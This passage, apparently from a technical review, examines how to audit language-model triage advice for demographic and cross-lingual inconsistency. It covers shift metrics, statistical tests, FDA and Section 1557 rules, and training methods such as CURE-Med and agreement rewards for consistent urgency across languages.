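The flip rate counts changes but not whether they make the advice more or less urgent. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, use measures that record the direction too. Let *ŷᵢ₀* be the ESI level a model gives to case *i*, and *ŷᵢⱼ* the level it gives after change *j*. The shift is Δ*ᵢⱼ* = *ŷᵢⱼ* − *ŷᵢ₀*. Because level 1 is the most urgent, a positive shift means less urgent advice. The main measures are:

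- undertriage shift = P(Δ > 0)
- overtriage shift = P(Δ < 0)
- significant shift = P(|Δ| > 1), meaning a move of more than one level in either direction

A case that moves from level 2 to level 4 has Δ = +2, so it counts as both an undertriage shift and a significant one. "Significant" refers to the size of the move, not to statistical significance. The measure compares the model's answer with its own earlier answer, so an undertriage shift isn't necessarily an error and may correct an earlier answer that was too urgent.

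An average shift can hide how often a system changes its answer. Across all the phrases that Aljohani and colleagues added, the open model GPT-OSS-120B gave a less urgent level in 20.3% of comparisons and a more urgent one in 20.4%. Its average shift was almost exactly zero, although it changed its answer about 41% of the time.

An audit that looks only for undertriage can also miss a serious inconsistency. Ticona and Anastasopoulos found that 48.5% of the crisis scenarios labelled "Medium" in English kept that label after translation, and the other 51.5% became "High". None was rated less urgent, but an emergency service would treat about half of them differently from the English originals.

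### Ten models and 352 children

Aljohani and colleagues tested ten open models on the records of 352 visits to a children's emergency department. Each model triaged each record as it stood, then again with one added phrase about a detail such as the patient's race, language, insurance or time of arrival. The prompt told the models to ignore most of these details, explicitly including language and the need for an interpreter.

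The team first ran every model five times on unchanged records, with the randomness turned off. Seven models gave identical answers each time. MedGemma-4B-PT gave the same answer in all five runs for only 3.7% of cases, so the team excluded it. This table shows how the other nine models responded to the seven demographic phrases, five about race and two about language.

| Model | No change | Less urgent | More urgent | Moved more than one level |
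|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned for triage | 95.4% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | 89.5% | 0.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | 87.4% | 7.7% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 10.0% | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.2% | 6.8% | 16.0% | 3.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 59.5% | 31.3% | 9.1% | 29.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.2% | 21.3% | 31.5% | 19.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3% | 20.9% | 36.8% | 31.2% |
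| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 28.3% | 27.4% | 44.3% | 54.9% |

Larger models and medical models were not reliably more stable. Repeatability didn't guarantee stability either. GPT-OSS-120B never changed its answer to an identical record, but it changed more than half its answers when the record included a phrase about race or language.

The paper reports the two language phrases separately only for Qwen2.5-7B and its fine-tuned version. The last row of the next table is a useful comparison because arriving during the day on a weekday should not affect how ill a child is.

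| Added phrase | Qwen2.5-7B: less urgent | Qwen2.5-7B: more urgent | Fine-tuned: less urgent | Fine-tuned: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Non-English, requires interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Regular weekday daytime arrival | 16.5% | 3.4% | 6.5% | 0.9% |

The "English" label changed 19% of the original model's answers, about as many as the weekday label did, so much of this model's sensitivity is probably a reaction to any added text. Unlike the other two, the interpreter label mostly made the advice more urgent. Aljohani and colleagues compare each label only with no label, but their percentages imply that at least 43 of the 352 children (12%) got a more urgent level with the interpreter label than with the English one.

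The interpreter label changed fewer of the fine-tuned model's answers than the weekday label did, so there is no sign that the model treats patients with the interpreter label differently. The totals don't rule this out, though, because the English and interpreter labels may have changed the triage levels of different children. If so, the model's answers differed between the two labels for up to 41 children.

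Auditors should add a neutral phrase to the records, such as the colour of the intake form, and measure how many answers change. This is necessary because rerunning an identical record when the model's randomness is turned off can give a noise floor of zero, even if the model is very sensitive to small changes in wording.

An audit also needs changes that should alter the answer, because a model that ignored all added text would otherwise score perfectly. When Aljohani and colleagues added "actively seizing on arrival", the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case and the original model did so in 85.8%. When they added a phrase about severe pain, the figures were 89.8% and 63.9%. So the fine-tuned model was less sensitive to irrelevant details without becoming less sensitive to symptoms.

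The evidence that this stability carries over to other cases is weaker. The team repeated the audit on 245 vignettes in the style of the ESI handbook, and the fine-tuned model kept its answer about 96% of the time. But the paper also lists 245 handbook-style vignettes among the fine-tuning data. If they are the same ones, this wasn't a test on new cases. The fine-tuned model also learned from triage levels that nurses assigned, so it may have learned their biases.

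Every record was in English, which matters most for comparing languages. The interpreter label tests how a hospital tool's output changes when a nurse notes that the family needs an interpreter, so a model could pass that test and still misread a message in Hindi.

### A worked example

In an invented audit, a chatbot gives advice on 200 cases in English and Hindi. When the auditors run the English version twice, the urgency of the advice differs on 12 cases (6%). When they compare an English run with a Hindi run, it differs on 34 (17%). The Hindi advice is less urgent in 26 of those and more urgent in 8.

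The excess over the noise floor is 17 − 6 = 11 percentage points, so changing the language changes the advice in about 11 more cases per hundred than asking again in the same language does.

The auditors also want to know whether the changes lean in one direction. If they were random, about 17 of the 34 should go each way. McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the answers differ, measures how far the split is from even:

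(26 − 8)² / (26 + 8) = 324 / 34 ≈ 9.5

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.2% of the time, so the Hindi advice does seem less urgent. The net shift is 18 cases, or 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15 points.

The excess measures how much more often the advice changes with the language than with a rerun, and the test measures whether those changes lean in one direction. If the 34 changes had split 17 to 17, the test would give zero, but the excess would be just as large. Neither number shows which language's advice is better. If the English advice sends too many people to hospital, the Hindi advice may be an improvement.

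The subtraction also assumes that the Hindi answers vary as much between runs as the English ones. Suppose that on one case the model recommends emergency care with probability *p* in English and *q* in Hindi. Two English runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two Hindi runs with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and an English and a Hindi run with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the first two expressions from the third leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only if *p* = *q*. Auditors should therefore rerun both languages and subtract the average of the two rerun disagreement rates. If the Hindi reruns in this example differed on 20 cases (10%), the average floor would be 8% and the excess would be 9 points.

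Testing many languages makes false alarms more likely. In their audit of race and sex, Lee and colleagues corrected for multiple testing by multiplying their *p*-values by ten. The invented result would stay below the usual 0.05 cut-off after that correction (0.002 × 10 = 0.02), but an auditor who tested 40 languages and multiplied by 40 would get 0.08, which is above it. Lee and colleagues also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives more weight to larger shifts. It is a good addition to McNemar's test, which treats a move of one level the same as a move of three.

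### When the sample is too small

In Wong's experiment, Gemini sent the English-speaking patient to the emergency room in 9 of 30 runs, a rate of 30% with a 95% confidence interval of 16.7% to 47.9%. If two languages both had a true rate of 30%, their measured rates over 30 runs each would differ by at least 10 points nearly half the time. Wong's English and Chinese rates differed by 10 points.

With 90 emergency recommendations in 300 runs, the interval would narrow to about 25–35%. But the extra runs would only make the estimate for the same headache case more precise. The auditors need more cases to learn how the chatbot treats patients in general.

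Small samples can also hide real differences. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Interpreting MRI Reports* compared German and English on 35 cases. Bing was right on 30 in German and 33 in English, with a *p*-value of 0.25. That value implies that only three answers changed between right and wrong, all in favour of English. Three changes can't produce a smaller *p*-value in the exact version of McNemar's test, which requires at least six, all in the same direction, to get below 0.05.

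The same limit applies to the comparison of Polish and English by Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5 made the right hospital decision for five more patients in English. Even if every decision that differed between the languages had favoured English, the *p*-value would have been 0.0625.

A larger audit is feasible if software can extract the urgency level from each response. Suppose the urgency of the advice differs between two languages in 10% of cases, with a net shift of 3 percentage points toward less urgent advice in one of them. An auditor would need about 870 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that shift.

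### What should count as a pass

For supporters of consistency, a pass should mean that the same patient in the same place gets equally urgent advice in every language. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because an audit of ten cases would nearly always pass by that standard. The auditors should decide beforehand how large a shift they can tolerate and require the whole confidence interval to be within that limit. If they allow a net shift of up to 3 points toward less urgent advice, the invented Hindi result clearly fails, because its interval runs from about 3 to 15. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, published by the UK's medical devices regulator (MHRA) about its AI testing programme, similarly recommends thresholds that are "clinically meaningful and statistically detectable".

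Supporters of adaptation think a model should pass if its advice matches that of a panel of clinicians who practise where the patient lives. Those clinicians disagree with each other, so auditors could compare each one's advice with the rest of the panel's, then compare the model's advice with the panel's in the same way. The model would pass if its advice differed from the panel's no more than a typical clinician's does.

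A chatbot can be consistent across languages and still disagree with local clinicians, or agree with them and look inconsistent. Suppose American clinicians would send 60 of 100 patients to the emergency room, and Indian clinicians would send only 45 of the same patients. A chatbot that sends the American panel's 60 patients in every country is consistent, but it disagrees with the Indian panel on at least 15 of them. A chatbot that follows each panel in its own country looks inconsistent if auditors compare English messages from Houston with Hindi messages from Mumbai.

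Stating the location in each message resolves most of this conflict. A good audit would require the chatbot to give English and Hindi speakers in Mumbai the same advice, and would require that advice to match what doctors in Mumbai recommend. Messages with no location need a separate score, because the two sides still disagree about them.

### What regulators and developers do now

US regulators have described much of this audit but don't yet require it. In August 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA would test the finished product rather than the underlying model alone. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, lists the proposed tests, which include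 repeated runs, paraphrased questions, and performance across dialects, accents and levels of literacy. The tests also cover undertriage and overtriage, which the FDA calls under- and over-escalation.

None of this is binding. FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper isn't guidance and sets no expectations about evidence. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. A separate FDA draft guidance on AI devices, also nonbinding, mentions repeatability studies and subgroup analysis, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

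In the discussion paper, the FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Innolitics strongly supports this trade, partly because testing before launch can bankrupt small companies. This trade would work less well for languages with few speakers. A service that gets 1% of its messages in Somali has to receive 87,000 messages to collect 870 Somali ones, and patients could get bad advice in the meantime.

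Hospitals already have a binding but vague duty not to discriminate, including by national origin, through "patient care decision support tools". The duty comes from the same Section 1557 regulations that cover machine translation (Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). It has applied since 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). It also covers other healthcare providers and health insurers, and Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* confirms that the tools include AI.

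These organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure characteristics such as race or national origin, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule doesn't prescribe a test or require separate results for each language. It is also unclear whether a message typed in Hindi counts as an input that measures national origin. An audit like the one above would be good evidence of reasonable efforts, but a hospital could probably comply without one.

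Some developers of small systems publish results by language. Jha and colleagues, for example, reported how many urgent cases their maternal health chatbot caught in English, Hindi and Assamese. No maker of a major general chatbot seems to publish triage results this way. The orthodontic study recommends that clinics demand that vendors evaluate each language separately, which may be quicker than waiting for the FDA. A clinic should ask how many cases the vendor tested in each language, how often reruns disagreed, and how many answers became more urgent or less urgent.

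## Training models to give consistent advice

If an audit shows that a model gives Hindi speakers less urgent advice, the developer can work around the problem by using selective routing, using activation steering or rewriting the patient's message. Training changes the model itself, so it needs no extra step for each message. A clinic that uses ChatGPT can't retrain it, so training methods are for people who build models or run open ones.

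### Three goals that are easy to confuse

A developer can train a model to answer in the user's language, to be correct in each language, or to give the same answer across languages. Researchers use "consistency" for more than one of these goals. In *CURE-Med*, it means answering in the language of the question.

A model's accuracy can differ widely from how often it answers in the language of the question. On *CURE-Med*'s own test, GPT-5-mini got 89.9% of the Hausa questions right but wrote only 43.0% of its answers in Hausa. Claude 3 Haiku wrote 67.7% of its Yoruba answers in Yoruba but got only 25.8% right.

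### How CURE-Med trains a model

*CURE-Med*, published in January 2026, trains models for the user's language and for correctness. It starts from Qwen2.5, a family of open models that is now out of date, and works as follows:

1. **Data.** GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions in 13 languages from a US health site. The team dropped questions that three small models all got right, and questions that were ambiguous or that came across differently between languages. GPT-4o turned the rest into 15,774 open questions with one correct answer each, which native speakers and medical reviewers checked.
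2. **Supervised stage.** The model learned to imitate about 10,000 worked answers from GPT-4o. These reason mostly in English, with phrases from the other language mixed in, and give the final answer only in the language of the question.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote 16 answers to each of about 2,500 further questions, GPT-4.1 scored them for correctness and language, and training shifted the model towards the answers that scored best. The score was 0.65 × correctness + 0.30 × right language + 0.05 × right format.
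4. **Order of languages.** Reinforcement learning began with French, Japanese, Spanish and Vietnamese, then added Korean, Thai, Turkish and Bengali, and finally Amharic, Yoruba, Hausa, Hindi and Swahili. By the paper's formula, 85% of the examples at each new stage came from the earlier languages, so that the model wouldn't forget them.

Under this scoring, a correct answer in English to a Hausa question gets 0.70 and a wrong answer in perfect Hausa gets 0.35. The score does not measure whether the Hausa answer agrees with the French one.

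The results below are averages over the 13 languages.

| Model size (parameters) | In the right language: original | In the right language: fully trained | Correct: original | Correct: supervised stage only | Correct: fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3.8% | 57.6% | 6.2% | 23.0% | 28.3% |
| 3 billion | 8.4% | 74.3% | 10.8% | 39.1% | 42.9% |
| 7 billion | 25.4% | 85.2% | 29.6% | 50.0% | 54.4% |
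| 14 billion | 35.6% | 90.3% | 41.8% | 61.9% | 63.7% |
| 32 billion | 41.5% | 95.0% | 49.7% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

At every model size, the supervised stage produced at least three quarters of the gain in accuracy. When the team reversed the order of languages in the reinforcement stage and began with the lowest-resource ones, the 7-billion-parameter model got only 36.6% right, which is worse than with no reinforcement learning.

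These gains are large, but the test favours the method because GPT-4o wrote the questions, the reference answers and the reasoning that the model imitated, and also graded the test. Results on exams from other sources were more mixed. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 51.8% to 46.7% on Japanese questions, and the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 80.5% to 75.0% on questions in simplified Chinese, which wasn't one of the training languages.

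The training also left large gaps between languages. The fully trained 7-billion-parameter model was right 77.9% of the time in French and 17.1% in Amharic, so it can't be giving French and Amharic speakers equally good advice, even though it scores 85% for "consistency".

One of the worked answers includes invented clinical findings, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use this recipe for triage. The question describes a woman with pain in the upper right abdomen, nausea, vomiting and a history of gallstones. The reasoning includes a fever of 38.5°C and tenderness on examination, neither of which appears in the question. A model that learned to do this could invent a normal temperature as easily as a fever.

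### Rewarding agreement between languages

In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (June 2026), Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe train a model to give the same answer across languages. Their method starts with questions in English only. The model translates each question into the other languages itself, then answers every version 32 times. An answer earns more reward the more often it appears across all the languages.

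Let *pₖ*(*y*) be the share of the model's answers in language *k* that equal *y*. With *L* languages, the average share is

*q*(*y*) = (1/*L*) Σ *pₖ*(*y*)

and each answer *y* earns a reward of ln *q*(*y*). The reward is 0 if every answer in every language is *y*, and it becomes more negative as *y* gets rarer. The formula contains no correct answer, so nobody has to label the questions. That is attractive for medicine, where labels need clinicians.

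The team trained on 1,000 maths questions and tested the models on school maths problems in 11 languages. Average accuracy rose from 33.1% to 40.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, from 44.2% to 59.3% for the 7-billion version and from 55.2% to 76.9% for the 14-billion version. Rewarding agreement between languages contributed more to the 7-billion model's gain than to the 1.5-billion model's. When the team rewarded models only for giving consistent answers within each language, the 7-billion model gained 4.6 points instead of about 15, and the 1.5-billion model gained 5.6 instead of 7.8. The 7-billion model got slightly worse in Swahili (19.8% to 17.6%).

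Elhady and colleagues tested the method mainly on mathematics and didn't test it on triage. They also used one set of science questions, where the gains were 2 to 5 points. The method needs answers that software can compare across languages, such as numbers. An urgency letter from A to D would work, but free-form advice would first have to be converted into a letter.

### When most of the languages are wrong

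Suppose the model gives ten answers in each of five languages about a patient with a severe asthma attack, who should go to the emergency department now (D). In every language except Thai, its usual answer is to see a doctor within 24–48 hours (C).

| Language | Answers C (wrong) | Answers D (right) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 1 |
| Spanish | 9 | 1 |
| Hindi | 9 | 1 |
| Swahili | 9 | 1 |
| Thai | 2 | 8 |
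| Total | 38 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Reward, ln *q* | ln 0.76 = −0.27 | ln 0.24 = −1.43 |

The wrong answer, C, receives a higher reward in all five languages. Training therefore pushes the model towards C even in Thai, where it usually gave the right advice before. The trained model will probably be perfectly consistent and undertriage this patient in every language.

This can also happen on maths questions, but it is probably more likely in triage. A sum has many possible wrong answers, so wrong answers tend to differ while right ones match. Triage with four urgency levels has only a few, so wrong answers often match too. If each of five language versions independently got a case right 80% of the time, a majority would be right on 94% of such cases. If each got it right 40% of the time, a majority would be right on only 32%. Rewarding agreement should therefore improve advice on cases the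 model usually gets right and worsen it on cases the model usually gets wrong, such as the asthma case that ChatGPT Health missed nearly every time.

### Choosing which language leads

Another method gives confident answers more weight. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, multiply the probabilities a model gives each answer in two languages, then train it towards the result. If the model gives D a 90% chance in English and 40% in Swahili, and C the rest, the products are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for D and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for C. Rescaling these to sum to 100% gives D 86%. A confident mistake in one language would spread to the other in the same way.

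The developer can also raise one language's probability to a power, which makes the model's answers in the other language follow that language more closely. The team tried this with English and Swahili on general knowledge questions. The consistency score, which measures how similarly the model ranks the possible answers in the two languages, was 49.4 before training.

| Language that leads | Consistency score after training | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
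|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.2 | −4.8 points | +2.3 points |
| Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 points | +0.2 points |
| English | 56.6 | About the same | +4.2 points |

The setting with the highest consistency score lowered accuracy by nearly 12 points for English speakers and barely raised it for Swahili speakers. It was the worst of the three settings, but a developer who looked only at consistency would have chosen it.

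Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with this method on 390 high-school economics questions also made it more consistent on anatomy (59.5 to 70.4) and medical genetics (70.4 to 80.7). Its accuracy in languages other than English rose by 3.8 points on anatomy and 7.0 on medical genetics. These gains from economics questions are encouraging, but the medical questions came from exams, not triage cases.

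### Anchor cases and heavier penalties

The obvious safeguard is to add anchor cases to the training, for which clinicians have set the right urgency, and reward the model for matching them. In the asthma example, a single anchor case would give D the higher reward in all five languages. The same clinical judgment can be used for every translation of a case if the patient's location stays the same, but someone still has to check the translations.

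Liu and colleagues' results suggest that training models to answer correctly can produce much of the gain in consistency by itself. When they trained five models on general knowledge questions with labelled answers, consistency rose in four of them at least as much as it did with their label-free method. This makes sense, because two correct answers to the same question always agree. Adding agreement training after the labelled training raised consistency further in all five models.

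Clinicians can't label every case, so the training should also penalize undertriage more than overtriage. *CRS-Triage* (2026) does this with a table of penalties *A*(*y*, *c*) for choosing level *c* when the true level is *y*, with larger penalties when *c* is less urgent than *y*. The expected penalty is Σ *A*(*y*, *c*) *p*(*c*), where *p*(*c*) is the probability that the model gives to level *c*. A model that gives substantial probability to sending an emergency patient home is therefore penalized even if its most probable level is correct.

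Similar weights could help when a case has no label. Suppose the developer uses the 50 asthma answers as a rough estimate of the truth, which gives D a 24% chance of being right, and counts undertriage as five times as bad as overtriage. The expected penalty is then 0.24 × 5 = 1.20 for answering C and 0.76 × 1 = 0.76 for answering D, so D is the better choice even though it is the minority answer.

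D wins only if its share is above 1/6, or about 17%. If the model had never answered D in the other four languages, D's share would be 8 of 50, or 16%, and the wrong answer would win again. Penalties can correct the answer when the model has some doubt, but they can't replace anchor cases when it is confidently wrong.

Heavy penalties for missed emergencies can also lead a model to call everything an emergency. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026), which uses a language model to improve triage programs over many rounds, scores each program as 0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × the share of emergencies caught. Catching 10 percentage points more of the emergencies therefore raises the score as much as about 1.8 points of accuracy. It also rejects any program with an accuracy below 50%, which rules out programs that send everyone to hospital. A multilingual version would need to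 apply that limit to each language separately. Otherwise, a model that is weak in Zulu could avoid the penalty by overtriaging Zulu speakers, and good results in other languages would hide the problem.

Some of this may not need training. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) reused the ChatGPT Health vignettes and counted the borderline cases as emergencies. GPT-5-mini caught 42% of the emergencies and referred 8% of the other cases. The models that reasoned at length separated the two groups well, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94, so the problem seems to be more the referral threshold than the models' ability to distinguish the cases. Capable models shifted their behaviour in the intended direction when told in plain words how much worse undertriage is than overtriage.

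### The language the model reasons in

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English even when the question is in another language. In *HealMed*, the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B reasoned mostly in English in all seven of the Thai responses that showed reasoning, but in only two of the nine Japanese ones. A nurse in Bangkok checking the model's reasoning might want it in Thai.

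Forcing a model to reason in the user's language can make its answers worse. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this by starting the model's reasoning with a sentence in that language. On hard maths problems, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model's use of the requested language from 46% to 98%, but its accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On much easier problems, the same model lost no accuracy. Further training on 100 or 250 examples per language made a smaller model use the requested language more often, but its accuracy still fell.

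Rewarding a model for responding in the question's language can also lower its accuracy. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on maths questions in German. Its accuracy averaged 61.4% across six languages, but none of its responses to German questions was consistently in German. When the team told it to use the question's language and based half the reward on this, it complied 99.9% of the time in German, but its average accuracy fell to 52.0%.

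According to *MED-COREASONER*, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2 both did better on health questions when prompted to reason in English, and the improvement was largest in Swahili.

The loss isn't inevitable, though. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, trained three small models on moral dilemmas, using only examples of the models' own reasoning that had led to the right answer. Accuracy, measured by F1, rose by 3.7 points on average on the main test, and use of the user's language rose by 62 points in the model whose reasoning they examined.

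For triage, it seems best to let the model reason in whatever language works and to require only that the reply be in the patient's language, as *CURE-Med* does in its tests. Reasoning in English risks bringing in American assumptions about when to go to hospital, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Training and retrieval for local guidelines

Supporters of adaptation want models to learn from natively sourced data, meaning exams, guidelines and cases from the country itself. Bui and colleagues cite the developers of CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark, who warn that translating English tests "may result in contextual incongruities to a local region". The Swahili questions in *CURE-Med* aren't translations, but their medical content comes from a US site, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn where Kenyan practice differs.

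The alternative to retraining is retrieval, in which the system searches a set of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the patient's message. If a country changes its guideline, the developer replaces the document. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) uses retrieval with guidelines from NICE, which writes them for England, and instructs the model to use nothing else. These guidelines suit patients in England, but patients in Nigeria would need a different set.

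*MED-COREASONER* searches the MSD Manuals, a medical reference published in many languages, using the question in both English and the local language. Adding retrieval to step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy from 80.0% to 82.3% on one medical exam set in eight languages and from 67.1% to 69.9% on another.

These gains are modest, and they don't show that retrieval adapts advice to a country. The manuals are sorted by language, so a patient in Madrid and one in Mexico City would get advice based on the same Spanish edition. The exams also contain the same questions in every language, so they measure general medical knowledge rather than knowledge of how practice differs between countries. A fair test would present the model with the same case set in several countries and have clinicians in each country judge the advice.

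If the system selected guidelines by the patient's country rather than the language of the message, English and Hindi speakers in Mumbai would get advice based on the same Indian document. The search could still find the right passage for one message and miss it for the other, so an auditor would need to check both what the system retrieved and what it advised.

### Training for equal urgency

A literature search found no medical training method that rewards models for assigning the same urgency across languages, though one may exist. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) trains models to prefer the same replies in English and another language, but it uses 3,000 general-purpose prompts. Aljohani and colleagues fine-tuned a triage model that became less sensitive to irrelevant details, but they trained it on records in English.

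A developer could combine existing methods by starting with anchor cases from clinicians in each country, penalizing undertriage more than overtriage, and then rewarding agreement on unlabelled cases. The agreement reward should compare only messages that state the same location. Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase correct differences, and comparing a message from Houston with one from Mumbai would do that.
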